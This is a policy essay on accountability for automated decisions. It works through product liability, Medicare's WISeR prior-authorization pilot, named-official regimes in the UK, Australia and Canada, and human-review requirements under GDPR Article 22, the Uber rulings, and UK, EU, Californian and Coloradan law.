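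The protection for unintended uses seems fair. A firm that sells a score for planning staff levels shouldn't be held responsible when an agency uses it to refuse claims. But the developer writes the description of the intended use. A firm might label its score "for information only" while selling it to agencies that it knows will use it to refuse thousands of people, and a court would have to decide whether to believe the label. The act also creates no new right for individuals to sue. The state's attorney general enforces it, and until 2030 must give a firm 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed.

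The EU's revised Product Liability Directive looks at first like the strongest tool. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product, including AI systems that a supplier runs on its own servers. An injured person has to prove only that the product was defective and caused the damage, not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order firms to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The maker of a defective component can be liable along with the maker of the whole product, and neither can use a contract to exclude its liability.

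But the directive covers only death and injury (including medically recognised harm to mental health), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. A person who wrongly loses a benefit or a loan has lost money, which lawyers call pure economic loss. According to the directive's preamble, such loss does not trigger liability by itself, and neither do discrimination or breaches of privacy. Information isn't a product either, so the broker's stale record would probably fall outside the directive whatever harm it did. A patient whose illness gets worse because defective software delayed treatment has a much better case. A refused applicant who develops diagnosed depression might have one too, though the cause would be hard to prove. The European Commission had proposed a companion law to ease other claims about AI, including claims for discrimination, but withdrew it in 2025.

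### Medicare's WISeR pilot

The United States is in effect testing the idea of handing decisions to suppliers. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities, traditionally paid for most procedures without advance approval. In January 2026 it began a six-state pilot called WISeR, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for 13 services that the government considers prone to fraud or misuse, and earn a share of what Medicare saves.

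One of these services is a steroid injection in the spine. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, a cattle farmer who drives two and a half hours to Oklahoma City for one every quarter. In February he made the trip and learned that he now needed approval first. He went back about a month later, so he spent ten hours driving for one injection.

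A technology company reviews the case whether a doctor asks for approval in advance or treats the patient and then submits a claim. The contractors that process Medicare's claims still formally pay or refuse them, but have to follow the company's determination. In a legal decision, *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" from the contractors to the companies. The health department replied that Medicare's coverage rules hadn't changed. GAO answered that a new decision-maker with a new way of earning money could still change the outcomes, and that the department should have submitted the plan to Congress first.

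Appeals go through Medicare's existing process, so the companies don't hear them. But only a refused claim can be appealed, so somebody has to carry out the procedure first and risk not getting paid. A doctor who would rather wait can resubmit the request as often as necessary and ask to discuss it with a clinician at the company. The agency in charge, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), explains the arrangement in its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*. Patients with questions about a determination should ask their doctor, and doctors should ask the company, though CMS also has a helpdesk.

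CMS pays a company for each refusal that meets its conditions, based on what the service usually costs in the region. To discourage unjustified refusals, CMS requires a licensed clinician to confirm every refusal. The company gets at most one payment per patient for each service, however often the doctor resubmits, and loses it if the refusal is overturned. CMS also audits decisions and reduces payments for poor accuracy or slowness. According to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained by suing CMS, a low quality score cuts payments by only 5% to 10%.

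Losing the payment when a refusal is overturned is a real penalty, but it applies only if someone appeals. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* found that people rarely appeal such refusals by private insurers, although 67% of appeals succeed in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare. If patients in WISeR behave similarly, the companies will keep their payments for many refusals that an appeal would have overturned, just as they do for refusing procedures that patients didn't need.

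WISeR had a rough start. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix Health in Washington state, refused more than it approved. Medicare Advantage insurers refuse about 12% of standard requests, but WISeR covers only services that the government already suspected were overused, so the comparison is loose. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes warning letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days instead of three. The Arizona company hadn't sent any decision letters. Innovaccer, in Ohio, missed two dates for opening its online portal, and CMS threatened to withhold its payment. The companies that replied mostly blamed the rushed launch. Some of the mistakes were probably approvals, since EFF found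 that Innovaccer had planned to approve every request automatically until its software was ready.

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the first study of the results in JAMA in October 2026. In *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, Levin-Scherz (2026) reports that spinal steroid injections fell by 7% in the six states while they rose by 14% elsewhere, and that use of the other services in the pilot fell by 22%, compared with 4% elsewhere. Use of services that CMS had planned to include but left out hardly changed, which suggests that the reviews caused the drop. Brown University's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) emphasizes how quickly use fell, but the effect had faded by the second quarter. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in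 use* points out that the study couldn't determine whether people needed the care they went without, so nobody can yet say whether the pilot prevented waste or harmed patients.

The companies in WISeR meet most of the conditions for owning a decision. They receive the doctors' complaints, hold the evidence, and can change both individual results and their own systems. They are weakest on the last condition, that an owner should be worse off if it leaves errors uncorrected, because a wrong refusal can earn them money. So a supplier's control over a decision isn't enough reason to leave it in charge. Who profits from a refusal matters at least as much. Deployers can have the same problem, and the benefits agency does. CMS has kept the power to withhold payments or remove a company, and its letters suggest that it is willing to do at least the first. Congress may settle the matter sooner. The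 Senate voted 50 to 46 in July against taking up a repeal, but the current government funding law expires on 11 December, and opponents could use the next one to stop the pilot.

### Whether shared ownership becomes nobody's ownership

An obvious worry about making suppliers share responsibility is that the applicant will again find no one who accepts it. If the agency, the scoring firm and the broker all own the refusal, the agency can blame the score, the firm can blame the record, and the broker can say the agency should have checked. Each also has less reason to look for faults if it expects to pay only a fraction of the cost. Thompson made a similar complaint about holding everyone in a government collectively responsible.

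Defenders of shared ownership reply that several organisations can share the liability while one of them stays the point of contact. European law already has a model for this in the GDPR. When two organisations jointly decide how to use personal data, they must agree on who does what and can name a contact point, but regardless of that agreement, the person affected can exercise their rights against either one and claim full compensation from either one. A rule that only divides fault is less generous, because the applicant may have to collect 60% from one firm and 40% from another, and bears the loss if one of them has gone bankrupt.

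Under this arrangement, the applicant would deal only with the benefits agency, which would reconsider the case and pay. The scoring firm would have a separate duty to investigate the fault, fix the score and warn its other customers.

The reply works better for compensation than for repairs. A court can order the scoring firm to reimburse the agency, but the payment doesn't fix the formula, and a firm with 40 customers may prefer to pay one of them and change nothing. Cobbe and colleagues also note that joint responsibility assumes the parties can reach an agreement, while firms several steps apart in a chain may not know of each other. The broker has never heard of this refusal, and it will keep selling the same record to everybody else unless the agency tells it and can make it act.

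## The case for a named official

Somebody at the benefits agency has to tell the broker about the stale record. The law can place that duty on the agency, but the staff who answer the phones, confirm refusals and manage contracts might each assume that telling the broker is someone else's job. An institution acts only when someone in it has to, so on this view every automated system needs an identified official who answers for it.

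Punishing the institution may not be enough. If a court fines the benefits agency, the public pays, and whoever bought the risk score may have left years ago. Suppose the agency names its director of claims as the official responsible for the risk score, and the director could lose the job over the 1,000 wrong refusals a month. The director then has a personal reason to find out about them, and staff who notice a problem know whom to tell. Thompson's proposal to appoint overseers in advance had a similar purpose. The agency would still owe the applicant a correct decision if the director resigned, so naming an official doesn't replace the deployer's duty.

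### The Senior Managers Regime

British finance has the most developed version of this idea. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had avoided blame because so many people and committees shared responsibility. The Senior Managers Regime began with banks in 2016 and has covered most other financial firms since 2019. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) run it.

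The regulators approve people for the most senior posts, such as chief executive or head of risk. Each of these managers has a statement of responsibilities, which lists what they answer for. Banks also keep a map of how the statements fit together, which should reveal any activity that no manager is responsible for. When a bank breaks a rule, the regulators can look up whose area it happened in.

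Regulators can then take action against the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach or stop it continuing, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains. They have to prove the failure. (Parliament first legislated to make bankers prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped that requirement before the regime started.) A manager who took sensible precautions passes this test, even if customers suffered badly.

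Fines against individual senior managers have been rare. The first, in 2018, was £642,430 for Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, who had tried to identify a whistleblower. A later case is closer to the benefits agency's situation. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform, and many customers couldn't get at their money. The regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. In 2023 the PRA also fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised the platform's supplier properly. His fine was less than 0.2% of what the bank paid, but it shows that a manager can be personally answerable for how a firm handles its suppliers.

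UK authorities have decided to rely on the same regime for AI. In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators were consulting on how to make the regime less burdensome, and the FCA has consistently said it doesn't intend to write AI-specific rules. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised this as a "wait-and-see" approach and said the authorities were "not doing enough", according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. The committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how much assurance senior managers need before relying on an AI system. The FCA has promised examples of good and poor practice, Addleshaw Goddard reports, but in June it repeated that there would be no new rules, according to Buzzacott's *AI in asset management*.

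The first reforms of the regime took effect on 24 April 2026. A firm filling a vacancy now has 12 weeks to apply for a new manager's approval, where previously it had to receive approval within that time (FCA, 2026). The candidate can do the job until the regulator decides, so the post need not stay empty, and the conduct rules for senior managers apply in the meantime.

A senior manager at a bank usually has the authority to have a loan application reconsidered, and to change or suspend a system in their own area. The reasonable steps test also gives the manager a reason to make sure that complaints and warnings reach them. The regime's main strength is that a manager who does nothing can be personally fined or banned from the industry. Its weak point is access to evidence, because a statement of responsibilities doesn't oblige a supplier to open its files.

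The role covers outcomes only indirectly. The regulators can't use this test unless the firm has broken a rule, and a loan refusal can be wrong without breaking one. The FCA's Consumer Duty narrows this gap by requiring firms to try to achieve good outcomes for retail customers. Because the test is about the manager's conduct, good records also help a manager pass it. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) reports that a number of firms are revisiting their "Reasonable Steps frameworks", the procedures by which managers show that they did what the regulators expect. Some of that work will prevent harm, but some will only document that managers followed procedure.

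### Australia's accountable officials and use case owners

Australia's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (Digital Transformation Agency, 2025) requires most federal agencies outside defence and intelligence to appoint an accountable official, who answers for whether the agency follows the policy. Each agency must also appoint an accountable use case owner for each significant use of AI.

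The requirement to name owners is new. Under the previous version, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountable officials* stated that the policy didn't make these officials responsible for their agency's uses of AI, so an agency could have had an accountable official but nobody accountable for a harmful system. The current version took effect on 15 December 2025 and gave agencies until 15 December 2026 to name the owners. Agencies have until 30 April 2027 to deal with older uses they haven't yet assessed, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment*. A federal benefits agency would need an owner for its risk score, because the policy applies to AI that materially influences administrative decisions about people.

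Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability*, the owner registers the use, makes sure their agency assesses its impact, monitors and evaluates it, and rechecks the assessment when something important changes. A board or senior executive must also govern any high-risk use, with a review at least once a year of whether it is working as intended.

Most of this is compliance work, although an owner who monitors a system properly will learn about some of the harm it does. The standard recommends good records, and the Digital Transformation Agency's rules on impact assessment suggest only that agencies could use contracts to get information about suppliers' updates. The standard sets no penalty for an owner who does nothing, and it gives the owner no power to reconsider a case or suspend the system. A director of claims would already have some of these powers, but a project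 manager who became the owner might have none.

Agencies can also split an owner's accountability, for example between the business and technology sides, and an owner can delegate the work. Splitting accountability makes sense when nobody understands both sides, but it could recreate the many hands problem that a named owner is meant to solve. Social Cyber similarly warns that the wider framework's flexibility may make agencies less consistent. An agency can choose a stronger arrangement. In one that ANU Cybernetics reproduces, a system's owner and an executive sponsor share responsibility for reducing harm from AI and for obeying the law, and they answer to an executive board.

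The applicant probably wouldn't find out who the owner was. The register lists each owner's name and email address, but it is an internal document that the agency shares with the Digital Transformation Agency every six months. Agencies must give the public a way to report concerns about AI safety (Digital Transformation Agency, 2026), but whether a report reaches the owner depends on the agency.

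### Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making

In Canada, by contrast, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* normally makes the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme that uses the system responsible. This is a senior civil servant who already has staff and a budget. The directive has applied since 2019 and covers systems that only help an officer decide as well as those that decide alone.

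Before a system goes into use, the department fills in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire about the system. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and the percentage scored puts the system in one of four levels. Another 41 questions cover the department's efforts to reduce the risk. If those answers earn at least 80% of the available points, the department can take 15% off the risk score.

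The level determines who must approve the system and whether a human must make the final decision. The table combines the directive's 2023 text with changes the government proposed in November 2024.

| Level | Risk score | Expected impact | Who approves the system | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none | Nobody (2023); the assistant deputy minister (proposal) | The system |
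| II | 26–50% | Moderate | Nobody (2023); the assistant deputy minister (proposal) | The system |
| III | 51–75% | High and hard to reverse | The deputy head, who runs the department | A human |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high and irreversible | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers | A human |

The 15% reduction can move a system to a lower level. A system with 90 points scores 53%, which is Level III. With the reduction, it has 76.5 points, or 45%, and drops to Level II. The department then no longer needs a human to make each final decision or the deputy head to approve the system. Good precautions may justify lighter rules, but the reduction is based on the department's own answers.

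The government amended the directive in June 2025, partly to "strengthen senior-level accountability", according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. Systems already in use had until 24 June 2026 to comply with the new version (The Button Newsletter's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*).

The assistant deputy minister has more of an owner's powers than the Australian use case owner. When a department licenses a supplier's software, the official must ensure that the government keeps the right to access and test it for audits, investigations and court cases. The official must also monitor the system's results. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed adding a duty to record complaints, unexpected effects and staff overrides, and to use these records to find and correct problems.

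The directive is weaker on individual cases. It requires the official to tell people how they can challenge a decision, but not to decide the case again. It also doesn't expressly give the official authority to stop the system, though the head of a programme can presumably stop using one of its tools. The Treasury Board can impose consequences on departments and individuals who break the rules, but a department could comply with all of them and still refuse people wrongly. The applicant could at least find out who is responsible, because the questionnaire asks for the assistant deputy minister's name and the department has to publish the results.

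### The moral crumple zone

Naming an official may only give the institution someone to blame. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, described this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, and Elish argued that the human operator of a highly automated system can similarly protect the technology by taking the blame. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) summarises the problem as responsibility falling on the nearest human, even one who had little meaningful control.

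One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. The pilots did make mistakes, but because of automation they had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and then they had to take over during an emergency.

At the benefits agency, the caseworker who confirmed the refusal is in this position. The director of claims is much further from the individual case, but may have chosen the score and signed the contract for it. Naming the director could therefore move blame from the caseworker to someone with more control. Abarca was also a senior executive whose job included supervising the supplier.

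The objection is much stronger when the named official is junior or new, or has the title without the powers. Suppose the agency makes a data analyst the owner of the risk score. The analyst can report the wrong refusals, but the finance department controls the money, the contract forbids changes to the formula, and only the chief executive can suspend the system. When a newspaper discovers the refusals, the agency can announce that the analyst was responsible and has left.

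### Matching responsibility to power

Defenders of named officials reply that nobody should hold such a post without a budget, evidence and the authority to stop the system. The budget is easy to underestimate. The benefits agency issues 240,000 refusals a year. If checking whether each one relied on an out-of-date job record took ten minutes, the agency would need 40,000 hours, a year's work for about two dozen full-time staff. A director who has to find the 12,000 wrong refusals without extra money doesn't really own them.

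The director must also be able to get evidence from the suppliers, and to suspend the score without first persuading the people who benefit from it. If the chief executive refuses the director any of these things, the chief executive should answer for the result. An agency could have the director make such requests in writing and the chief executive sign any refusal.

The UK's reasonable steps test already makes some allowance for a manager's lack of power, because it is based on what the regulators could reasonably expect of somebody in the manager's position. This protects a powerless manager from unfair punishment. But if the analyst is excused for lack of power and nobody above the analyst has a duty, then once more nobody is responsible for the harm. So either the responsible person needs more power, or someone who already has that power must take on more of the responsibility.

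Senior people can get around this by arranging not to know. A director can ask for monthly summaries that leave out complaints, or hint that bad news is unwelcome. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients, officials left unfavourable legal advice in draft. Harsher penalties for knowing about a problem and doing nothing make it more tempting to stay ignorant.

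Rules can accidentally encourage departments not to investigate risks. Canada's questionnaire tells departments that don't know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. This is strict for questions about precautions, because a department gets no credit for precautions it can't confirm. But it is lenient for questions about risk, so a department that never investigated a danger may end up with a lower impact level than one that found it.

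The best answer is to treat avoidable ignorance as a failure in itself, as Thompson did. In the UK, some stakeholders have argued that it is unduly burdensome for senior managers to answer for AI systems they don't fully understand. The FCA considers it reasonable to expect a manager to have some understanding of these systems, according to HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026). The director of claims should know what the risk score predicts, how old its data is, and how often it is wrong, but need not be able to rebuild it. A director who never received this information should have to explain why. This standard would still be hard to enforce against someone who carefully left no trace of having been warned.

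### Holding the post and making the judgement

Even a well-informed official with all the necessary powers may be answerable for a judgement they never made. Ye illustrates this with academic peer review. A researcher who submits an AI model's objections to a paper is formally responsible for the review, but may be unable to evaluate or defend the objections. Finding out that a reviewer used AI doesn't show whether they made the judgement themselves, since another reviewer might use the same model and check every objection.

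*The Decision No One Authored* (Walton, 2026) gives an example closer to automated decisions. A recruiter chooses from a list of applicants that software has ranked by how likely they are to become "high performers". The recruiter can override the ranking, and the firm knows who signed off on each choice. But the software's definition of a high performer came from old hiring records that the recruiter never examined, so the most important question was settled before the recruiter saw the list. Walton argues that an institution can hold someone responsible because they control a system, even if no one exercised the judgement.

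The director of claims could be in the same position. Somebody set the threshold at which the software queues an application for refusal. If the scoring firm chose it as a default, a director who signs the annual assessment may not realise there was a choice.

Ye proposes that institutions set "judgment ownership checkpoints" by identifying the decisions for which a person must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the result, respond to challenges and take responsibility for correction. The benefits agency could make the choice of threshold one of these decisions. The director would then have to see how many wrong refusals to expect at several thresholds, choose one, and write down why its expected number, perhaps 1,000 a month, was acceptable.

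Ye and Walton offer arguments and examples, but neither tested whether checkpoints lead to better decisions. A busy director could sign this form as carelessly as any other. Blame should depend on who made the judgement, or negligently failed to make it, but the duty to correct a mistake can belong to whoever holds the post.

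## The case for a human reviewer of each decision

The main reason for giving ownership of a decision to the person who reviews the individual case is that the reviewer can learn about circumstances such as an applicant's lost job. The software uses only the information somebody decided in advance to record, and the director of claims could set every threshold sensibly and still never hear about the lost job. The applicant may have a dismissal letter and three months of bank statements with no wages in them, and a reviewer can read both and approve the claim.

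The argument goes back at least to Aristotle, who observed in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that laws have to be general, so cases the lawmaker didn't foresee will eventually arise. In such a case, a fair judge decides as the lawmaker would have if present. For example, a rule that treats regular bank deposits as income works for most applicants, but it gives the wrong result when the deposits are loans from an applicant's sister to cover the rent. Nobody can list every such exception in advance, so somebody needs the discretion to recognise them.

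The US Supreme Court added a duty to give reasons in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), which concerned people whose welfare payments New York City had stopped. The city let them object in writing, but the court thought many of them couldn't write well enough to make their case. It required a hearing before payments stopped, led by an impartial person who had not made the original decision. That person had to explain the result and identify the evidence for it. The ruling protects people who already receive a benefit, so the applicant in the example couldn't rely on it directly. Having to give reasons probably also improves the decision. A reviewer who has to write "our records list a current job" is more likely to notice that a dismissal letter in the file contradicts those records.

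A reviewer still does not fully own the decision. The agency can give a caseworker the authority to reverse a refusal, but hardly ever the authority to change the score. The caseworker also risks little by confirming a wrong refusal, whereas an auditor may well notice a wrong payment. Discretion also means that two reviewers can decide the same case differently, and that a confident applicant may do better than a frightened one. The law has mostly dealt with what a person has to do before their involvement counts as review.

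### Article 22 and the Uber cases

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It prohibits these decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person affected, such as a borrower refused a loan, can usually ask for a human to intervene.

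Article 22 doesn't explain what the human has to do. Europe's data protection authorities tried to do so in guidelines they finished in 2018. They wrote that a company can't escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that the person involved needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines don't bind courts, but two cases involving the ride-hailing company Uber have since tested how seriously judges and regulators take the idea.

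Drivers in Britain and Portugal brought the first case after Uber closed their accounts on suspicion of fraud. Uber replied that its specialist staff had made the decisions, and in 2021 a lower court in Amsterdam accepted this. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023, finding that the human involvement had been little more than symbolic, partly because Uber hadn't shown what qualifications or knowledge those staff had. So a company that involves people in a decision may also have to prove that their involvement was more than symbolic.

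The second case began in France, where 171 drivers complained through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group. The French regulator passed the complaints to its Dutch counterpart, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the incidents took place between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software temporarily shut out drivers it flagged for possible fraud or whose customer ratings were too low, and permanently shut them out if the ratings stayed low. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while shut out. The Dutch regulator decided that these were fully automated decisions, which the GDPR prohibits, and that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about them.

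Uber's fine, announced in August 2026, was €824,990,000. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that only Meta has received a larger one under the GDPR. The suspected frauds included unnecessary detours to raise the fare. A driver can often answer that accusation if asked, for example by explaining that a road was closed.

Uber called the fine disproportionate and has appealed, but no court has ruled yet. It said its current policies include human review, drivers can contest a suspension, and software alone no longer closes an account permanently. The regulator accepts that the violations have stopped. But Uber's last assurance covers only permanent closures, and a driver who can't work for two weeks because of a false alarm loses that income whatever happens afterwards. The fine goes to the Dutch state, so it doesn't compensate drivers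 for lost income.

### How a powerless reviewer can defeat the rule

If the law restricts only decisions that are "solely" automated, the cheapest way for a deployer to avoid the restriction is to add a person who changes nothing. Suppose the benefits agency has a caseworker click "confirm" on each of its 20,000 monthly refusals. At ten seconds a case, this takes about 55 hours a month, or roughly a third of one employee's time. Spending ten minutes on each would again take about two dozen employees. If both arrangements satisfied the law, few agencies would pay for the second.

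In *Strange Loops* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez, Karen Levy and Daniel Susser distinguish whether a human really has authority over a decision from whether a human appears to. Usually the two match, as with a judge's sentence, which is visibly a human decision, or a speed camera's fine, which is visibly automated. But some services that claim to be automatic depend on hidden workers, which the article calls "faux automation". It calls the reverse, a decision that only looks human, "skeuomorphic humanity", and the caseworker's click is a good example. Designers call a feature skeuomorphic if it imitates an older object, as a phone camera's shutter sound does.

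Brennan-Marquez and colleagues argue that a false appearance of human involvement is harmful in itself, because it misleads individuals about what they are dealing with and makes automation harder for the public to govern. An applicant who thinks a caseworker read the whole file may see little point in asking another caseworker to read it. City council members who hear that a human approves every refusal may not think to ask about the score.

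The loophole is narrower than the law's wording suggests. Under the SCHUFA ruling, a score can itself be the automated decision, even if someone at the bank signs the refusal. In the Uber case, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined what staff had actually contributed, not just whether they were involved. But both cases took a determined claimant several years, and a refused applicant usually can't tell whether the caseworker spent ten seconds or ten minutes on the file. More recent laws try to close the loophole by describing what counts as real involvement.

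### Newer tests in Britain, the EU, California and Colorado

In Britain, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026. A company can now generally let software make significant decisions by itself, unless it uses sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, or relies on one particular legal basis for using people's information. It has to tell people about the decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act also changed the test for a solely automated decision, which is now one with "no meaningful human involvement", so in principle a company can no longer avoid these rules by adding a token reviewer.

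The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains what human involvement keeps a decision from being solely automated in ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), guidance issued in March and still a draft in June. The reviewer has to look at every case, since spot checks leave some people with no review, and must do so before the decision takes effect. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count. A personnel manager's involvement does count if the clocking-in system flags an employee's lateness and the manager studies the record before deciding on a warning. The caseworker in the benefits example had the authority to say no and acted before the letter went out, but relied on the score without looking any further, so the refusal was probably solely automated under the ICO's criteria.

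It is less clear whether that helps the applicant. The agency would have to provide "human intervention" on request, but the Act doesn't say that this second human's involvement must be meaningful. By contrast, when the police deny people these safeguards, for example to protect an investigation, the Act requires them to reconsider the decision themselves with "meaningful human involvement". For the intelligence services, a process doesn't count as entirely automated if it gives a human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision, even if nobody takes it. With Parliament's approval, the government can also define by regulation what counts as meaningful, so a future minister could raise or lower the standard.

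The other tests cover much of the same ground but differ in the details.

| | UK (ICO draft) | EU AI Act, Article 14 | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Discretion and authority to alter the decision | Able to disregard, override or reverse the output | Authority to make or change the decision | Authority to approve, modify or override the decision |
| Evidence | The relevant data and factors | The output, which the person must be able to interpret | The output and any other relevant information | Relevant, available primary evidence |
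| Knowledge | Trained to understand the system's logic, limits and risks | Able to understand its capacities and limits | Knows how to interpret and use the output | Trained, and able to see its intended use, limits, kinds of input and main factors |
| Deference | Involvement must have an actual impact | Able to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output | Must analyse the output | Must not default to the output |
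| Timing | Before the decision takes effect | While the system is in use | Before the decision | After a bad outcome, on request |

Article 14 is the weakest of these for an individual applicant, because it is mainly a rule about design. The supplier has to build a high-risk system so that people can understand it, override it and stop it. Article 14 generally requires people (two of them) to verify each result only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. An agency could buy a system that allows overrides but give its caseworkers no time to make them. Article 14 also won't apply until the postponed dates for high-risk systems.

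California's rules start on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they cover only systems that substantially replace human decision-making, meaning that the business acts on the output without human involvement as the table describes it. Businesses covered by the rules must either let people opt out or offer an appeal to a reviewer who can overturn the decision, with exceptions that include some hiring and admissions tools. As under the GDPR, a business can avoid the rules by adding a human reviewer, but California partly closes that gap by requiring the reviewer to be competent. The rules also apply only to fairly large businesses and those that deal heavily in personal data.

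Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on the same day, a person can request meaningful human review and reconsideration of a decision that goes badly for them if the software's output "materially influenced" it. This means that the output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome. The right applies even if a human took part in the original decision, so a deployer can't avoid it by adding a caseworker who clicks "confirm". Two clauses in the definition of meaningful human review are also stricter than their equivalents elsewhere. "Primary evidence" presumably means the dismissal letter and not the broker's summary of the applicant's career, although the act doesn't define it. A reviewer who "does not default to the system output" has to reach a conclusion that doesn't rest on the score.

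The act has large exceptions, however. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) point out in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* that most decisions by hospitals and health insurers fall outside it. Fraud-prevention activities do too, so a benefits agency that described its risk score as a tool against fraud might owe the applicant no review. Tools that only summarise or draft are also exempt, so the language model that condenses applicants' files would be exempt. The act expressly covers decisions about public benefits, but it defines a deployer as "a person doing business in Colorado", and it isn't obvious that a city agency is one. People can have wrong facts corrected under the act, but not scores or predictions.

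### The dispute over Colorado's draft rules

The biggest limit on the Colorado right is that a deployer has to offer review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The legislature left the attorney general to clarify that phrase in rules due by 1 January 2027. The attorney general's office published a first draft in August 2026 and a revised one on 6 October, and held a hearing on 26 October.

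The August draft turned review into what the law firm Seyfarth called "a staffed, documented process". Where feasible, the reviewer had to be independent of the original decision-maker, could not be that person's subordinate, and had to be able to work without the software's help. The draft listed factors for judging what is commercially reasonable. It also presumed that review was required after severe and irreversible denials of basic human needs, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*.

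Business groups want the limit to apply more widely. NetChoice, which represents internet companies, asked the state to confirm that the number of decisions, the size of the organisation, the cost and the supply of qualified reviewers all affect what is reasonable. Cost is a fair consideration. If a tenth of the people whom the benefits agency refuses asked for a review, and each review took half an hour, the agency would need about seven full-time reviewers. A very small firm might have nobody to spare. But volume is a poor reason to limit reviews, because it would give an organisation a stronger excuse the more people it refused. The savings from automation also grow with volume and could pay for the reviewers.

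SIFMA (2026), a trade association for the securities industry, objected to the independence rule, arguing that a reviewer's competence and authority should matter, not their place on the organisation chart. SIFMA has a point about expertise, since the person who best understands an unusual loan application may work closely with the person who refused it. But *Goldberg v. Kelly* required a decision-maker who hadn't made the first decision, and a subordinate who has to tell the boss about a mistake is poorly placed to find one. The words "where feasible" already excuse small firms that can't comply. SIFMA also wanted the state to remove or narrow the draft's "stay requirements", which would presumably put some decisions on hold during a review. Without a stay, a successful review may be worth very little to someone who has already been evicted.

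The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, made the most sustained case against the October draft. In a letter to the attorney general, Crenshaw (2026) writes for the Chamber that the statute requires "only" review by a trained individual with the authority to override the decision, and that the draft rule goes further. This reading leaves out three of the five parts of the definition that the legislature enacted: the primary evidence, the ban on defaulting to the system's output, and the information about how the system works. Without those three, a trained caseworker with the authority to override could sign off on a decision without opening the file.

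The Chamber's other main objection is stronger. The October draft presumes that an output materially influenced a decision if it concerned the person, the decision-maker looked at it, and it was "consistent with the outcome". As Crenshaw writes, this confuses correlation with causation. At the benefits agency, 95% of the refusals are correct, so a perfect reviewer who gave the software's output no weight would still agree with 19,000 of the 20,000 refusals. The draft would presume that the output materially influenced those decisions, just as it would for a reviewer who clicks without reading. Crenshaw argues that firms would then have less reason to pay for careful review.

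But a deployer can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the reviewer independently considered substantial information. In practice, this makes deployers keep evidence of what their reviewers did, which only they could do. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) proposed asking instead whether a person has the practical ability and authority to override the output, "not whether they routinely do so". An authority that nobody has used in 20,000 cases, about 1,000 of them wrong, is hard to tell apart from no authority, even though agreement alone proves nothing. CCIA (2026), a trade group for the computer industry, went further and asked for a presumption that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the act whenever a human retains full authority over the decision. The legislature had mostly removed the incentive to add a powerless reviewer, and CCIA's proposal would bring it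 back.

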